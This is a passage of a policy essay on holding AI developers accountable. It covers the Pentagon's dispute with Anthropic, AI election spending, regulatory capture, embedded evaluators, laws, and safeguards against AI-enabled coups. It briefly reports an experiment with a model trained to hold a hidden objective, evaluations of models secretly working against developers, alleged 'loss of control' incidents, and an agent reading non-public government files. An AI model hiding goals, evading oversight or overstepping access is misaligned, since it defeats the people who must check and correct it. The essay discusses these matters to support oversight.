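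The judges' readings of the same events are harder to reconcile. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The D.C. Circuit thought this gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. The government has also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

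For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the ban across the rest of government. Contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case, because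 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### May a supplier refuse a lawful order?

Hegseth makes the same complaint about unelected executives as critics of AI companies do, and it should be taken as seriously when it comes from a government. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but can't remove Amodei, as a Business Insider commentary summarised in Briefly's *The next big power struggle* points out. If he can forbid a lawful military use, he has a say in defence policy that nobody authorised.

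The government's best evidence is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon could ask for an exception to the two restrictions, but would have to call the company in real time. An executive in San Francisco might then have decided what a commander could do during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the restrictions. Even so, a fixed rule would have been easier to defend than one with exceptions the company grants by phone.

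Refusing to sell something is different from vetoing its use, though, especially when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon and perhaps left it with a worse product, but it didn't stop the government from doing anything lawful. The refusal would have been much closer to a veto if Claude had been the only system able to do the job, or if all the leading companies had refused together.

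Anthropic's defenders can also question how much protection the word "lawful" offers. Government lawyers initially decide what is lawful, often in secret. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that they may buy what anyone else can. An analyst can use such data to follow only a few people, but an AI system might follow millions. This could happen without anyone breaking a law, and voters can hardly punish officials for a programme they have never heard of. That gives anyone worried about a head of state with perfectly obedient machines another reason to want suppliers who can refuse.

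Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government in court, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the military relies on (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). But he says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Lin says the government may take its business elsewhere. If both are right, Anthropic and the Pentagon could simply have stopped working together, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The punishment is harder to justify, especially the order that other companies stop dealing with Anthropic at all.

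Anthropic's restrictions are still not a good substitute for law, because the company could drop them at any time. In the same month as the dispute, it abandoned a commitment to pause or delay its models if safety measures fell behind, according to Briefly's summary. Its surveillance rule also protected only Americans. Congress could ban or expressly permit the uses that worry Amodei, and voters could remove the members who made that decision.

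### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who sits in Congress, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees took opposite sides on AI regulation in 2026. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

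| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future had 41 wins out of 48, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its help. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with the 41 wins unless one leaves out the safe seats and the Democrats. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports in *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost.

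The network's largest general-election bet was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Estimates of what committees tied to it spent on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so it is hard to tell from her defeat whether the money helped or hurt.

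Alex Bores's defeat is an even better warning against reading results off budgets. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher. People often cite the race as proof of what AI money can do, but the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. (Campaign finance records give a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.)

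The spending may also influence lawmakers in ways that election results don't show. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might drop her own AI bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Wired that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate lawmakers in this way. That is a plausible account of its strategy, but showing that it worked would require evidence that lawmakers abandoned bills out of fear. Some evidence suggests that it didn't work. Bores said that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the New York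 Times.

Voters can judge this spending only if they can trace it. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to The Intercept's questions.

Individual donors gave far more than either network spent. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These people have many interests besides AI, so not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI policy. But an official who needs Musk's money for some other reason may hesitate to regulate xAI.

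Public First's money raises the same problem from the other side. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that it gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Wiener is going to Congress, where he will help regulate Anthropic. People who agree with Anthropic about regulation may be glad, but they ought to be as uneasy about the company helping to choose its regulators as they would be if it were OpenAI.

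### Lobbyists and officials

Lobbying costs much less than elections. Company disclosures show that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Meta spent about $24 million on all issues in 2024. The money mostly pays for people who know the subject and the officials. A congressional aide with two days to understand a bill may welcome a company's draft amendment without the company needing to offer her anything else.

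People also move between the industry and government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI in 2025 and received ethics waivers that let him keep some investments in the field. Michael was a senior executive at Uber before he joined the Pentagon. Tarun Chhabra moved from President Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Governments need some of this movement, because few people who have never worked with AI companies understand the technology. But an official may go easy on a future employer, or come to see problems as her former colleagues do.

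A person's employment history doesn't reliably predict their opinion on a particular issue, though. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, signed a brief supporting Anthropic against that administration in March 2026, and now works for OpenAI.

### Is AI regulation captured?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. A rule may be worth millions to a few companies while costing everyone else a few dollars each, so the companies fight much harder over it. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and his colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how capture might happen. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about.

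Regulatory capture is easy to allege because critics can treat a company's opposition to a rule as fighting regulation and its support as proof of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss try to avoid this by requiring evidence that a policy departs from the public interest and that the industry deliberately pushed it that way. A company's support for a bill can't establish either.

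OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given the developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. An injured person would find it harder to sue, and a developer could look for the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings were often far too generous. But a developer who has passed a demanding inspection might deserve some protection, so whether the defence is justified depends a good deal on who supervises the certifiers.

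AB 1405 looks much less like capture. It would make AI auditors register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but they can also more easily afford to comply with nearly every other safety rule.

The bills that companies oppose may reveal more than the bills they support. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a tougher bill by Wiener that would have let California sue developers over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's milder replacement, which became law. This pattern could mean that the companies want regulation only if it is light, or that they sincerely thought the first bill was badly drafted. The case for regulatory capture is therefore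 moderately strong for the lawsuit defence in SB 813 and weak for the rest.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is different because it created no law for companies to capture. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled for his administration against Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, which called it an agreement to "self-police". Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

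A voluntary promise is better than none, and an outside auditor might find problems that a company would have missed. But the promise becomes a means of capture if companies use it to prevent stronger rules, for example by telling Congress that the accord makes state laws unnecessary. Leading the Future was already campaigning for a single national framework. Whether Congress should override state laws was one of the main disputes between the super PACs, so the accord's effect on that dispute may matter more than its terms.

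### Inquiries with and without teeth

The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can demand internal documents and take companies to court. But an investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The agency had already opened one into OpenAI in 2023, and years passed without a public charge.

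Parliamentary hearings are weaker still, because a committee can't fine a company or order it to change a model. A hearing can make a company explain itself in public, and it may lead to a law. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had read non-public files on a government website, has held one.

Italy offers a clearer example of a public body getting results. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The authority could do this because it had a privacy law to enforce and could shut OpenAI out of a market the company wanted. It had no comparable power over whether OpenAI trained a more dangerous model in California.

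### Which government would Amodei obey?

The Pentagon dispute gives Amodei a good reason to prefer joint oversight by elected governments to control by a single government. When CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", but he didn't promise to hand over the company. Obsolete responds that there seems to be no situation in which he would accept being fully subordinate to any government or group of governments.

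The objection is to the word "right". If Amodei decides which combination of governments is the right one, he is choosing his own overseer, and someone who can do that can usually avoid a strict one. No such body exists yet, so saying that he would answer to it does not constrain him today. Critics made a similar complaint about Altman's changing plans for who should decide.

Like everyone, Amodei has views about which governments deserve obedience, and few of his critics would want him to hand Claude to any government that asked. His conduct in 2026 also suggests that he does recognise some authority. He refused a contract, which he was free to do, and when the government punished him for it, he asked the courts to decide. The real test would be a binding order that he thought was lawful but mistaken, and he hasn't yet faced one in public.

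Joint oversight of a company has a precedent. Under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to supervise Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, through a committee on which each government has a vote. Decisions must be unanimous, so no single government can use the company for its own purposes, which is the danger Amodei says he fears. But the governments wrote the treaty themselves, and Urenco did not choose which governments would supervise it.

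## What would make control of advanced AI more accountable?

The governments that supervise Urenco can block its decisions, but most of the oversight that AI companies accepted in 2026 gives nobody outside the company that power. Any proposal to make AI leaders more accountable has to cover who would gain a say, whether they could stop a decision, what new concentration of power might result, and whether anyone has tried any part of it.

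Outsiders' ability to stop a decision often depends on whether the limit on it is a company's promise or a law. As of early December 2026, some of the main measures stand as follows.

| Measure | Status | Could outsiders stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary pledges from September 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | No, but the state can seek fines |
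| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, but the state can seek fines |
| The EU's rules for general-purpose models | Law, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes, within the EU |
| Dario Amodei's principles for a federal law | Proposal from November 2026 | Yes |
| The Sanders–Casar ban | Bill in Congress | Yes, for superintelligence |

### Evaluators inside the companies

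In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

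An *embedded evaluator* works inside a company but for another organisation, and can tell the public what they find. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, so these terms are better than evaluators might have expected.

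OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer tells Apollo about a problem that left no other trace, OpenAI decides whether the public hears the details.

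OpenAI agreed not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators, but he says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

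Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR, which Anthropic chose, can only publish. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who also thinks the comparison hurts Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Even a large team can miss a lot. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although one American regulator had about 65 examiners working inside the bank. JPMorgan had far more staff and business to watch than Anthropic has, but the failure there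 is still a reason to doubt that six people are enough.

Illinois SB 315, which Anthropic backed, requires audits, so a company can't end them when it dislikes the results. Such a law will do more good if companies don't pick their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI law could copy this by making companies pay into a fund and having an agency assign the auditors.

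Until a law does that, evaluators gain knowledge and the ability to embarrass a company, but no power to stop it. Embarrassment can matter a lot to a company that has just sold shares to the public. There is also a small risk of a new concentration of power, because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations have the skill to replace it. If METR has a blind spot, both companies' evaluations may share it.

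### Whom do employees represent?

Employees already have the access that evaluators have to negotiate for. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and called for the ability to control the pace of what follows. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatories, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title.

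The endorsements make it hard to tell how much pressure the letter put on the companies' leaders. They may have changed their minds because of it, or they may have welcomed it because they already agreed. Employees can stop some projects. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But it dropped that promise in February 2025, and the employees who had objected had no way to enforce it.

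The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" spoke only for themselves. Engineers at AI companies are mostly well paid, many own shares in their employers, and the public did not choose them. They may also use their power to protect a chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They are more useful to the public as witnesses than as representatives, because they know things that outsiders don't. California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger.

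A law could also give employees a formal vote. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side can break a tie. A board like that at OpenAI in 2023 would probably have sided with Altman too. Forethought recommends that employees keep their influence over development even after AI could replace them. This would preserve a check that companies will have a growing financial reason to remove.

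### Laws with the power to stop a company

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though Lawfare notes that startups say they will still bear a compliance burden. Neither law lets the state block a model. California can still take a company to court, and in November it sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", but he has not yet proved this.

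In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as America's aviation regulator can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He also compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

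On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law that would cover only frontier AI companies:

- They would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Every frontier AI company would admit embedded evaluators.
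- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
- An agency could stop companies from training or releasing models whose abilities had outrun their safety measures.

Anthropic's CEO has proposed five principles for regulation, under which the authorities could follow a clear procedure to stop a model's training and internal use as well as its public release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A law based on these principles would have let an American agency block the release of GPT-6 Astra.

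The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. It is meant to prevent *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. The wait would slow progress more as AI research got faster. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build each generation and makes no progress on the next one while it waits. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to about 15 months, so progress slows by a fifth. If AI has cut the cycle to one month, the same wait stretches it to four, and progress slows by three-quarters. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

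Anthropic is trying a weaker version on itself, with a 14-day wait. It has also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and may delay it again. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

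Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would constrain companies in practice. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping another as its real policy. Legally requiring companies to produce a document is easier than deciding who should judge whether it is good enough.

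An agency that licensed advanced AI would acquire a good deal of power. Its head would probably owe the job to a president, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how an administration can use a security power against a company that annoys it. The agency would be safer if it had to publish its reasons, if companies could appeal to a court, and if the president couldn't dismiss its leaders at will, though American courts have lately become less willing to allow that kind of independence. Amodei would also let states impose stricter rules than Congress does, so that capturing one agency wouldn't remove every restriction.

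He would keep lawsuits as a separate check. A company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm even if it had obeyed every regulation. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, prefers *strict liability* for the most dangerous systems (*Keep the Future Human*, 2025). The company would then pay however careful it was. That would make it easier for a hospital to win compensation, because it wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company on another continent. Neither rule helps if the damage is more than the company can pay.

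The European Union's AI Act lets a public body order a company to withdraw an AI model. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce the risks. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, test models itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

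Europeans have an indirect say in this, since the parliament they elect approves the commissioners and can dismiss them all. But the Commission can't easily stop a company from training a model in California and using it only there. It has had its powers for just four months, so nobody knows whether it would order a popular model off the market, or whether the company would leave Europe instead.

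### Antitrust and open weights

Regulators can use antitrust law to limit concentration directly, by blocking mergers, breaking up companies or making them deal with rivals. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. Six months later he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app, but let it keep its browser.

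Antitrust gives customers more choice and rivals a better chance to compete, but it doesn't let voters decide what companies build. It may not even weaken a founder's control. If a court split Alphabet in two and gave existing shareholders the same classes of shares in both new companies, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would control both.

Antitrust law could also make a slowdown harder, because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products are acting much like a cartel and risk breaking the law. Amodei's plan for companies to agree on limits therefore probably needs a government to take part or grant an exemption. Government involvement would also be better for accountability, because a private agreement among five chief executives about how fast AI should develop would concentrate power even if its terms were sensible.

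Publishing a model's weights spreads power without court action, and companies have done it many times. But the company alone makes this irreversible decision, and the people who gain most are those with the chips to run a large model. The company may also keep some control through its licence. Meta's Llama licence, for example, required any business with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask Meta's permission. Developers who publish weights also often keep the training data private, so outsiders checking a model for a hidden loyalty lack some of the best evidence.

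### Public ownership and dividends

Public ownership can mean a share of the money, a share of the decisions, or both. In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed that large American companies give 2.5% of their value each year in shares to a national fund, which would also collect a tax on land and pay every adult citizen. Alaska has paid its residents a similar dividend from oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans could vote him out, but they had no guaranteed right to the money. A dividend from AI would make people richer without giving them any control over AI.

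Owning shares doesn't guarantee a say in how a company is run. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A government that took the same stake in Anthropic would have even less influence, because the founders could still outvote everyone else with their single share.

If the government took over the companies completely, as Ackerman proposes, it could stop any release. Voters would then have some influence over AI through elections. But the head of state would also control the systems that might make soldiers and officials unnecessary, so the design of the safeguards would be very important.

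### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends several safeguards, which companies and governments would need to have in place before AI is strong enough to help with a coup.

*Rules on permitted use* would go into government contracts and into the documents that tell an AI system how to behave. Systems would obey the law, refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI, and never serve a political party's interests when used in government. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officials, and judges might have a veto. Someone would still have to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, and if every system deferred completely to one committee, that committee could stage a coup. Forethought's main advice on this problem is to test the rules beforehand against a huge number of strange cases.

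*Audits for hidden loyalties* need unusually deep access. Forethought wants auditors to see the inside of the model, its training data and preferably the code and its history. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues supports this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed. The model wasn't trying to seize power, and a real plotter would hide the evidence more carefully, but the result makes the limits on evaluators' access look more serious. Companies would also need security that works against their own senior executives, with different teams controlling different stages of development.

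*Shared access* is meant to stop a few people from having far better AI than everyone else. Forethought would give the public access to AI help with strategy and planning where possible. If that were too dangerous, it would give legislators from all major parties, auditors and many employees the same access as the president and the company's executives. It would share military abilities less widely and have several government bodies oversee them.

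*Using several suppliers* for critical state systems would prevent a hidden loyalty built in by one company from spreading through the whole army. The AI used to design those systems also has to come from different developers, because robots from three manufacturers could all share the same hidden loyalty if they were designed with one company's AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish rules for how their models should behave, and the Pentagon buys AI from more than one company. Forethought is somewhat reassured that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests a weakness in that argument, because the Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's two restrictions but could turn to another supplier. Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but it also lets a leader look for one that will comply. A law requiring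 every supplier to include the same restrictions would prevent that.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some people would seize power only if the opportunity came without effort, and that leaders have a reason to agree on limits now, while they don't know who will end up with the strongest AI. That is a good argument for acting early, but it will persuade fewer people once one company or country is clearly winning.

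### One project or many?

People who want to end the race between companies sometimes propose a single project under public control. It could stop for safety without losing to a rival, spend more on security and apply one set of limits to all the work. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international project that would build the most advanced AI while governments banned everyone else from doing so. Forethought recommends avoiding a single project unless other risks make it necessary, because nobody outside it would know enough to check its work, and the army and the government would depend on one supplier.

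A made-up calculation shows why it is difficult to choose between one developer and many. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of breaking an agreed safety limit. The chance that at least one breaks it is 5% with one developer and about 40% with ten. Now suppose each developer's leader has a 5% chance of trying to seize power. A sole leader has no rival to stop him, so assume that he succeeds. Ten leaders are much more likely to include one who tries, so having ten is safer only if the others would stop about nine attempts out of ten. In reality, the head of a small company is less likely to succeed than a president with the country's only advanced AI, which favours having many developers. But the calculation suggests that adding developers doesn't help much unless they can restrain one another or the government can restrain them.

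A national project might not end the race either. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued against such a programme on the grounds that China would see it as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Schmidt and Wang came from the technology industry and had an interest in keeping AI private, but China's likely reaction doesn't depend on their motives.

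Some proposals fall between the two extremes. Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2023 that several democracies fund a network of non-profit laboratories, partly so that no single laboratory could take control. If a country does centralise AI development, Forethought proposes that private companies work with the government rather than being owned by it, that several of them be allowed to sell access to the resulting AI, and that legislators, courts and preferably allied countries help oversee it.

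*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers more broadly. It counts some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and businesses, and proposes that each check the others. The term "actor" describes the systems' influence and doesn't imply that AI is a person. Even so, a company could blame the fourth actor for its executives' decisions. The design also assumes a liberal democracy with working courts and elections, so it has less to offer people in China.

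Of these options, having several developers under common, enforceable limits seems the least risky for now. The developers already exist, and a government can license them without owning them. But the argument for this option weakens if one company gets so far ahead that the others can no longer check its work.

### International control, or a halt

National rules can't bind foreign companies or give foreigners a vote. Joint international control could do both to some extent, but in 2026 it is mostly a proposal. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can only advise. To be effective, an international authority would need the power to inspect data centres and stop training runs. Small countries would gain a say if they had votes in it, but people ruled by autocrats mostly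 would not. The authority would also be a prime target for capture. If the great powers had a veto, as they do in the Security Council, it would be unable to restrain the countries that matter most.

Aguirre wants governments to stop the development of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and smarter than people. They would first make companies measure and report the computing they use, then set hard caps on the computing used to train or run any system. He thinks this is enforceable because few companies make the specialised chips, and manufacturers could build the limits into the hardware. Companies could still make powerful tools for medicine or science. Aguirre would allow the more dangerous kind later only if people had learned to build and govern it safely, and "humanity as a whole" had deliberately decided to go ahead.

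Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The first reason is an objection to a pause that China doesn't join. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined. If he still wouldn't, his remaining reasons are the benefits and his confidence that AI can be made safe, and the public might weigh both differently.

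Under a halt, companies would need permission before building superintelligence, whereas at present people who object have to get a law passed before a company finishes building it. But the governments enforcing the halt would gain control over the world's most powerful computers, and they might be tempted to exempt their own armies. They would also decide what counted as permission. A treaty could reduce that problem by setting the procedure for lifting the halt before any government knew which outcome it would want. The procedure could, for example, require citizens' assemblies followed by votes in national parliaments.
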